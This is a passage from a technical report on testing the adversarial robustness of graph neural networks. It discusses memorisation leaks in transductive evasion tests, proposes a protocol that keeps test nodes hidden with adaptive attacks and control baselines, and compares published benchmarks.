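| Cora, random, 10% | Full graph | 79.9% | 16.6% | 0.33 |
| Cora, random, 10% | None | 62.1% | 37.2% | 0.73 |
| PubMed, snowball, 50% | Separate graphs | 85.3% | 3.9% | 0.16 |
| PubMed, snowball, 50% | Full graph | 87.1% | 1.9% | 0.26 |
| PubMed, snowball, 50% | None | 84.8% | 1.9% | 0.04 |

On Cora, removing all edges increased the accuracy gap but reduced the advantage. On PubMed, adding the edges between the two graphs halved the gap but increased the advantage.

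The two measures can differ because accuracy records only whether the top class is correct, whereas the attacker also receives the model's confidence. A model might classify training and test nodes equally well but with 99% confidence on training nodes and 80% on test nodes. *Semi-Leak* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in image classifiers trained with pseudo-labels. The models were about as accurate on test images as on training images, but an attack on one of them reached an AUC of 0.78. The models had memorised their training images in the sense that their predictions on them were more confident, whether correct or not.

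In graphs, the attacker may also be detecting differences in the nodes' surroundings. In the random Cora split, training nodes have 0.32 links on average when the graphs are separate, while test nodes have about 3.5. A GCN's outputs for isolated and well-connected nodes are likely to differ even if it has memorised nothing. With the full graph this difference in links disappears, and the membership advantage falls from 0.86 to 0.33. Removing all edges also eliminates the difference, so the advantage of 0.73 in that setting is better evidence of memorisation. The rise on PubMed may have a similar cause, because snowball sampling selects well-connected nodes and the full graph includes their extra links. Neither membership advantage nor the accuracy gap therefore measures memorisation alone.

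### Why these measures miss the transductive flaw

Both methods test for traces of the labelled training nodes, but the flaw in transductive evasion tests involves the test nodes, whose clean edges and pseudo-labels are available during training. The wrapper that restores a stored clean graph would have the same NCMemo scores as the GNN inside it, because storing edges doesn't change which labels that GNN has memorised.

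NCMemo could underestimate memorisation in a model trained with pseudo-labels. When NCMemo withholds a node's true label, self-training gives the node a pseudo-label instead. Suppose both models memorise every training target and 82% of the pseudo-labels are correct. Model $f$ then gets all the candidates right and $g$ gets 82% of them right, so the average memorisation score is only 0.18.

Membership inference has a related problem, because every node is present during transductive training. An attacker could still try to tell which nodes had pseudo-labels in the loss, but only if the experimenter had left some nodes out of the loss.

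Work on images gives some reason to expect memorisation in defended models. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested six defences and found that all of them increased the risk of membership inference. In one case, the attacker's membership inference advantage was 4.5 times that against an undefended model. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) used memorisation scores to identify unusual images in CIFAR-100. Adversarially trained networks fitted nearly all such images in their training set, but their robust accuracy on unusual test images stayed at around 10%.

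### A proposal for pseudo-labels

No published study appears to have applied leave-one-out memorisation to the pseudo-labels of a defended GNN, so the version below is a proposal.

Let $P$ be the set of nodes whose pseudo-labels enter the training loss, and let $\hat{y}_j$ be the pseudo-label of node $j$. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the complete second stage of training, including any simulated attacks, and $\mathcal{H}$ the graph that the finished model receives. The score is

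$$\mathrm{pmem}(j)=\Pr_{h\sim\mathcal{T}(P)}\big[h(\mathcal{H})_j=\hat{y}_j\big]-\Pr_{h\sim\mathcal{T}(P^{\setminus j})}\big[h(\mathcal{H})_j=\hat{y}_j\big]$$

Only node $j$'s term in the loss is removed. The node keeps its features and edges, and the first model, all its pseudo-labels and the training graph stay fixed. The score uses the pseudo-label even where it is wrong, because a model that memorised the pseudo-labels would repeat the first model's mistakes.

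Training many models, each on the pseudo-labels of a different random half of the test nodes, would give the scores for all test nodes at once. Suppose 200 models train on a paper's pseudo-label and 200 do not. If 196 of the first group and 120 of the second predict that label, the paper's score is $0.98-0.60=0.38$. Feldman and Zhang's error bound implies that 400 runs are enough for a standard error of at most about 0.1 per node. Measuring each of Cora's 2,205 test papers separately to similar precision would take more than 200,000 runs.

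The choice of $\mathcal{H}$ determines what the score measures. Using an attacked graph measures how much memory contributes to robust accuracy, provided that the attack adapts to each model. Using a graph without edges takes less compute and tests Gosch and colleagues' explanation that GPRGNN memorises pairs of features and pseudo-labels, since removing every edge would leave those pairs intact. The Label Disagreement Score, computed with pseudo-labels, could help find the papers where memorised answers and a general feature-based rule would differ most.

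Leave-one-out can miss stored labels, because it gives a score near zero when the model could have predicted the label without storing it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticises Feldman's score for measuring generalisation, and instead measures how well a network can predict random labels, which it can only memorise. This is a better test of whether a network stores information at all. For robustness, however, it matters more whether the model would have answered correctly without the leaked label, which leave-one-out tests directly.

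A low score would not rule out every kind of leakage. The pseudo-labels of a paper's neighbours also come from the clean graph, and they may reveal the paper's class even when its own pseudo-label is absent. Leaving out whole groups of linked papers would reduce this effect. Measuring memory of the edges themselves would require a different experiment, in which some clean edges are missing from training.

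## An evaluation that separates defence from leakage

Computing leave-one-out scores takes hundreds of training runs, so few papers on new defences are likely to include them. A robustness test that keeps the test nodes out of training prevents the leak rather than measuring it, and takes less computation.

### The protocol

The steps below largely follow the inductive experiments by Gosch and colleagues, with additions from other work.

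1. Fix the threat model. State whether the attack comes before or after training, what the attacker knows and can change, and the budget, both in total and per node. This determines the rest of the test: a poisoning test can stay transductive, but an evasion test needs steps 2 to 5. Fixing the budget in advance also stops researchers from choosing one that suits their defence.
2. Remove the validation and test nodes, with all their edges, before doing anything else to the data. Any calculation on the full graph can carry information about the test nodes. Sometimes the amount is harmless. Zheng and colleagues, for example, rescale node features with a mean and standard deviation that apparently include the test nodes, but these cannot store any one node's class. A low-rank approximation of the full adjacency matrix is worse, because it preserves much of the pattern of the test nodes' links.
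3. Do all training on the remaining graph, including pseudo-labelling, simulated attacks and any model of what normal links look like. Pseudo-labels are then safe, because no test node receives one.
4. Add the validation nodes to choose hyperparameters, and add the test nodes only when those choices are final. Retraining the chosen model on the enlarged graph would make the test transductive again.
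5. Spend the whole budget on edges that touch a test node, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues do, since a defence can undo other changes from memory. Give the number of changes as well as the percentage, because papers calculate percentages differently.
6. Attack adaptively, with several methods, and keep the lowest accuracy at each budget. A weak attack can make any model look robust.
7. Repeat the test on about ten random splits, using the same splits for every method, and report the standard error of the differences between methods. With ten splits, a 95% confidence interval is about three and a half times narrower than with three. (Random splits of one graph overlap, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.)
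8. Report clean and robust accuracy together, at several budgets. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of exactly 0% on the Wikipedia network Chameleon, because it had deleted every edge. That rate covers only nodes the model classified correctly before the attack, so it does not reveal any accuracy lost by deleting the edges.

### Why hiding the test nodes is not enough

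An evaluation with an inductive split can still use weak attacks. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none of their developers had used adaptive attacks. Most had designed the edge changes against an ordinary GCN and then applied the same changes to the defended model.

The team chose seven well-known defences before running any experiments, and designed attacks for each:

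- Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with little overlap in their features.
- SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation.
- ProGNN learns a cleaned-up graph together with the classifier.
- GRAND trains on randomly altered copies of the node features.
- GNNGuard cuts or weakens edges between dissimilar nodes.
- RGCN represents nodes as probability distributions and gives less weight to uncertain values.
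- Soft-Median-GDC is the SoftMedian defence from the earlier comparisons.

They tested the defences on Cora-ML and CiteSeer with five random splits, and tuned both the defences and an undefended GCN. For attacks on the whole test set, they summarised robustness as the area between a model's accuracy curve $c(b)$ and the accuracy of an MLP:

$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{MLP}\big)\,db$$

Here $b$ is the budget, $a_{MLP}$ is the MLP's accuracy, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the curve falls to that level. Larger budgets do not count towards the score. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve.

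Across evasion and poisoning, adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with transferred attacks. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN when the attacker targeted the whole test set, and most of the others did about the same as it. GRAND and SoftMedian kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than originally reported.

SVD-GCN failed on Cora-ML, where its accuracy fell to 9% under evasion with a 5% budget and to 24% under poisoning with a 2.5% budget. The paper doesn't state which figure belongs to which attack, but the order of its panels suggests this pairing. Random guessing among the seven classes would score about 14%.

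The attack on SVD-GCN illustrates what adapting an attack involves. The low-rank approximation filters out most of the false edges that a standard attack would add, and its gradients are too unstable to guide a search. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore used a simpler formula during the search:

$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A)\;\approx\;\mathrm{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W,\qquad W_{ij}=\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ii}+P_{jj})$$

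$\mathrm{LRA}$ is the low-rank approximation, $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, and $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The matrix $P$ projects onto the main eigenvectors of the clean graph, so $P_{ii}$ is close to 1 if the filter preserves changes at node $i$ and close to 0 if it removes them. For example, an edge between nodes with values of 0.9 and 0.7 has a weight of 0.8, while an edge between two nodes with values of 0.05 has a weight of 0.05. The search therefore concentrates on edges that the filter will preserve, mostly links to well-connected nodes. The team then tested those edges on the unmodified defence.

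The same approach works more generally. An attacker replaces or switches off whatever blocks the gradient, searches for harmful edges, and then tests them on the intact defence. Breaking Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour of work, and breaking SVD-GCN took about three days.

The team also transferred each attack to the other models. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model did the most damage to it. They published the attacked graphs as a quick first test for new defences. Failing this test shows that a defence is not robust, but passing it is only weak evidence of robustness. SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had not included the graphs designed against it.

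These experiments use adaptive attacks, but the models in the evasion tests trained on the full clean graph, including the test nodes. The paper does this even though it notes that evasion is of most interest in inductive learning. An inductive test with transferred attacks has the opposite weakness. Adaptive attacks cannot make up for the leakage, since the clean-graph wrapper would have withstood all of them.

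The study left out adversarial training, partly because it requires a clean graph, which a defender does not have after poisoning. It also attributed the gains from adversarial training up to then to "additional and orthogonal tricks such as self-training". Gosch and colleagues later confirmed this for the transductive setting.

### Controls

Even with hidden test nodes and adaptive attacks, a high score can have several causes. The controls below help separate these causes. Three are already in use in some form, and three are proposals.

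| Control | What it rules out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training without adversarial training | Crediting simulated attacks with a gain that comes from pseudo-labels | Used by Gosch and colleagues |
| Plain MLP | Calling a GNN robust when it would do better without edges | Used by Mujkanovic and colleagues and others |
| MLP trained on the defence's pseudo-labels | Crediting the GNN with robustness that features and extra labels can provide | Exists for faster prediction; proposed here as a baseline for robustness |
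| Clean-graph wrapper | Treating a high transductive score as proof of defence | Exists as a theoretical construction; proposed here as a row in results tables |
| Same method and test nodes in both settings | Mistaking recall of test nodes for a general rule | Proposal in this matched form |
| Genuine edges that arrive late | Rewarding a model for ignoring every change | Proposal for real graphs; synthetic versions exist |

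The wrapper's row requires no experiment, because it repeats the clean accuracy of the model inside it.

To compare the two settings, researchers would train one version of the defence with the test nodes in the graph and another without them. They would then attack both versions on the same nodes with the same budget, adapting the attack to each. They would also train and attack an undefended model in both settings, because removing nodes also leaves less data for training. Gosch and colleagues' results do not allow this comparison because their training budgets differed between the settings.

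The last control requires real links that the model has not yet received. Researchers could hold back half of each test paper's citations and record the model's predictions before and after adding them. The correct classes stay the same, but the model now has better evidence, so a model that uses edges should correct some of its mistakes. A harder version would add genuine and false links together. Synthetic graphs are still needed when new links change the correct class, as in the work on over-robustness.

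### Matching results to explanations

| Pattern of results | Likely explanation | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy barely falls under attack if the test nodes were present in training, but falls a lot if they were hidden | Memorised answers | Withhold the pseudo-labels of half the test nodes and compare the halves |
| Accuracy barely falls in either setting, and late genuine edges correct few mistakes | A general rule based mostly on features | Compare with an MLP trained on the same pseudo-labels |
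| Self-training alone gives most of the improvement on hidden nodes | More training labels | Try adversarial training without pseudo-labels |
| Accuracy survives transferred attacks but not adaptive ones | Weak attacks in the original test | Add a search that needs no gradients |
| Accuracy survives if the attacker can change any edge, but not if every change must touch a test node | Restored training edges, or an inefficient search | Compare the two attacks on an undefended model |
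| Accuracy on hidden nodes stays above both MLPs, and late genuine edges correct mistakes | A defence that still benefits from edges | Try stronger attacks and larger budgets |

These explanations can overlap. Suppose a team combines pseudo-labels with adversarial training in a GNN that can learn to give its edges less weight. The team uses adaptive attacks to test every version on the same 500 papers.

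| Model (invented figures) | Test papers during training | Clean graph | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN, ordinary training | Present | 82% | 67% | 54% |
| GNN, ordinary training | Hidden | 80% | 65% | 52% |
| GNN, self-training alone | Hidden | 80% | 70% | 61% |
| GNN, full defence | Present | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| GNN, full defence | Hidden | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| Wrapper around the ordinary GNN | Present | 82% | 82% | 82% |
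| Plain MLP | Hidden | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| MLP with pseudo-labels | Hidden | 70% | 70% | 70% |

At a 10% budget, the full defence loses only 2 points when the test papers are present, almost as good as the wrapper, but 12 when they are hidden. The ordinary GNN loses 28 points either way, so hiding the papers does not in itself make the attack more harmful. About 10 points of the defence's apparent robustness therefore depended on having the test papers during training.

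The defence still brings some real improvement, as it is 14 points more accurate than the ordinary GNN on hidden papers at a 10% budget. Self-training alone accounts for 9 of these points. Adversarial training adds the other 5 but lowers accuracy on the clean graph by 2 points.

The choice of MLP also matters. The defence beats the plain MLP at both budgets, but the MLP with pseudo-labels overtakes the defence at a budget of roughly 7%. The team would have missed this crossover if it had used only a transferred attack, which left the defence at 74% with a 10% budget.

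Finally, suppose that adding the held-back genuine links raises the defence's accuracy from 73% to 78% and the ordinary GNN's from 70% to 80%. The defence still uses edges, but gains half as much from them. The team could reasonably claim a useful improvement for new papers at budgets below about 7%, though far short of the near-perfect robustness in the transductive test.

### Two benchmarks with opposite weaknesses

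Large benchmarks could make such comparisons routine, but neither of the two main ones follows the whole protocol. The table compares them with the study of adaptive attacks.

| | Zheng and colleagues (2021) | Mujkanovic and colleagues (2023) | Ngo and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test nodes during training | Hidden | Present | Present |
| Attacks | Evasion | Evasion and poisoning | Evasion and poisoning |
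| Designed against the defence? | No | Yes | Mostly no |
| Targets | All test nodes, grouped by number of links | The whole test set, or 120 single nodes per split | 50 single nodes per run |

The Graph Robustness Benchmark by Zheng and colleagues has five graphs with between 2,680 and 659,574 nodes. Attackers know the graph but not the model, so they design attacks on a substitute model. To build the test sets, the benchmark ranks nodes by number of links, discards the top and bottom 5%, divides the rest into thirds and samples test nodes from each third. Comparing the thirds shows differences that an average would hide. On the largest graph, the top-ranked injection attack cut the accuracy of an undefended GAT from 59.9% to 42.4% on the least connected third, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% on the most connected.

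On the full test set of the same graph, that attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained GAT only from 67.9% to 67.7%, while the undefended version fell from 68.0% to 56.6%. The model cannot have memorised answers for these test nodes, because they were hidden. But the attack was transferred, so the small drop may mean only that the attack was badly suited to the defended model.

The benchmark ranks defences by a weighted average of their accuracy under different attacks, with the $i$-th most damaging attack weighted in proportion to $1/i^2$. If three attacks reduce a model's accuracy to 50%, 60% and 70%, its score is about 53%, compared with a plain average of 60%. The lowest figure, 50%, would better summarise worst-case robustness, since an attacker can choose the most damaging method.

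Ngo and colleagues criticise this benchmark for leaving out poisoning, attacks on single nodes, and graphs whose links mostly join nodes of different classes. Their own benchmark, from May 2026, includes all three but returns to the transductive setting. Each split uses 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.

Ngo and colleagues' most useful findings concern the choice of targets and the tuning of models. Earlier studies often attacked 40 nodes: 10 that the model classified confidently, 10 that it only just got right and 20 random ones. This can leave out well-connected nodes, which are hard to attack. When Ngo and colleagues added the nodes with the most and the fewest links, the attacks' success rates fell by an average of 9.8 points. For PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed, with three edge changes per target, the drop was about 26 points.

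However, the effect of links depends on how researchers set the attack budget. Ngo and colleagues allowed the same number of changes at every node. Mujkanovic and colleagues made the budget for single-node attacks proportional to the target's number of links, and found that nodes with one link were about as easy to attack as nodes with five.

Tuning hyperparameters changed success rates by 5.2 points on average, with individual differences from −16.4 to +19.1. On Cora and CiteSeer, tuned undefended models were generally more vulnerable than those with fixed settings, while on PubMed some were more robust. A defence can therefore look better or worse just because its developers tuned it more carefully than the baseline.

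### What the 2026 evasion results can show

The tests by Ngo and colleagues, like other transductive evasion tests, are better suited to comparing attacks on undefended models than to judging defences. The benchmark excludes adversarial training, the method for which Gosch and colleagues demonstrated memorisation, for the same reason as Mujkanovic and colleagues did. Other leaks remain possible. GRAND, usually the second-best defence on the citation graphs, also trains on unlabelled nodes. It makes several altered copies of the data, averages its predictions for each node across the copies, and trains its predictions on every copy to match a sharpened version of that average. In a transductive test, these averages work much like pseudo-labels for the test nodes.

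The poisoning results offer a partial check on memorisation, because Ngo and colleagues test each attacked graph twice, first on the already trained model (evasion) and then on a model retrained on that graph (poisoning). A defence that relied on clean information about its targets should do much worse after retraining. The results for GNNGuard and GRAND don't suggest much memorisation. With one edge change per target, GNNGuard's average misclassification rate on the citation graphs rose from 5.0% under evasion to 5.9% under poisoning, and GRAND's rose from 19.1% to 21.6%.

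RUNG, the model by Hou and colleagues that ignores edges between very different nodes, produced a larger gap on the two Wikipedia networks. Its average rate there was 1.5% under evasion and 13.0% under poisoning, while on the citation graphs the two rates were almost equal. Memorisation could explain this gap, but so could unstable training. The targets are nodes that the first model classified correctly, some only narrowly, and a retrained model may misclassify some of them even if the attack has little effect. Retraining on the clean graph with a different random seed would show how many predictions change without an attack.

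The attacks may also be too weak. The benchmark's crude baseline, which involves no optimisation, did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion tests against defended models, so the optimised attacks are probably missing the defences' weak points. Ngo and colleagues did run PR-BCD directly against some defended models, and found little difference from the transferred version. But a standard gradient attack can fail against a defence such as GNNGuard unless the attacker first modifies the thresholding step, which blocks the gradient for the edges it removes. The benchmark leaves out attacks adapted to a defence's core mechanism, on the grounds that real attackers would not know it.

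### Tuning on clean data before poisoning

Ngo and colleagues choose every model's hyperparameters on the clean graph and keep them when retraining on the poisoned one. Strictly speaking, this is a leak, since a defender who receives only a poisoned graph has no clean graph to tune on.

The leak is far too small for a model to memorise the test papers' classes. The largest search in the benchmark, for GRAND, covers 4,374 combinations of settings, and choosing one conveys about 12 bits. Recording the classes of the roughly 2,170 test papers in Cora would take up to about 6,000 bits.

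Tuning on the clean graph could still bias the results in either direction. It might help a defence choose a filtering threshold that suits genuine links, or it might favour settings that rely heavily on edges, which would make the model more vulnerable. The bias is probably slight in this benchmark, because each attack changes only one to five edges near a single target and would barely affect validation accuracy. The bias could be much larger when an attacker poisons several per cent of all edges. A stricter test would repeat the tuning on each poisoned graph, or at least on a sample of them to check whether the chosen settings change.

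### Random and time-based splits

Gosch and colleagues hide random nodes in every graph except ogbn-arxiv, where they use the supplied split, which reserves newer papers for testing. A random split is better for detecting memorisation because the hidden nodes do not differ systematically from the training nodes.

This evaluation is less realistic as a model of a growing graph. When researchers put a random paper back into a citation network, it returns with its own references and with citations from later papers. A newly published paper has only its references. Each link is a reference for one paper and a citation for another, so new papers would have about half as many links on average, or roughly two on Cora instead of four. Fewer links probably mean less robustness. Ngo and colleagues report that the misclassification rate on Cora, averaged over four undefended models and three strong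 attacks, is 84% for papers with two links and 65% for papers with four.

A time-based split avoids this problem by training on older nodes and adding newer ones in order. However, the newer nodes may also differ in subject matter and vocabulary, which can lower accuracy without any attack. Researchers can separate this effect from memorisation by training a second version of the model with the newer nodes present and testing both versions on those nodes. Gosch and colleagues' comparison with ogbn-arxiv can't separate the two, because that graph also differs from the others in size and number of labels.

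Time-based splits need dates, which the standard version of Cora does not include. The direction of each citation gives a rough order of publication, since papers usually cite older work. Where dates exist, as they should in a payment system, it makes sense to use a random split to look for memorisation and a time-based split to estimate performance in use.

### The cost of the protocol

Most of the computation goes into tuning. Ngo and colleagues count 453,461 training runs, of which 354,501 were for choosing hyperparameters. They tried 2,187 combinations for a GCN on each split of each graph. Such searches take very long for slow defences. RUNG took an average of 71 minutes to train on PubMed, so trying its 216 combinations on five splits would take about 53 days on one processor. Even with a limit of 120 hours per split, the team could fully evaluate only three attacks and two undefended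 models on ogbn-arxiv.

The protocol does not need searches of this size. The invented example has seven models to train, since the wrapper needs no training. Testing 27 combinations of settings for each model on each of ten splits takes 1,890 tuning runs, fewer than Ngo and colleagues used for a GCN on a single split. Some of these runs use adversarial training, which makes them much slower because it includes many simulated attacks. Adaptive attacks add to both computing time and researchers' time.

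The order of the tests can further reduce the work. The wrapper's score is available as soon as the clean model is trained, and the MLPs need no edge attacks. The published collection of attacked graphs can then expose some weak defences before anyone designs a new attack. If a defence is already less accurate than the MLP with pseudo-labels at the intended budget, there is no need to design a stronger attack, because it can only widen the gap.
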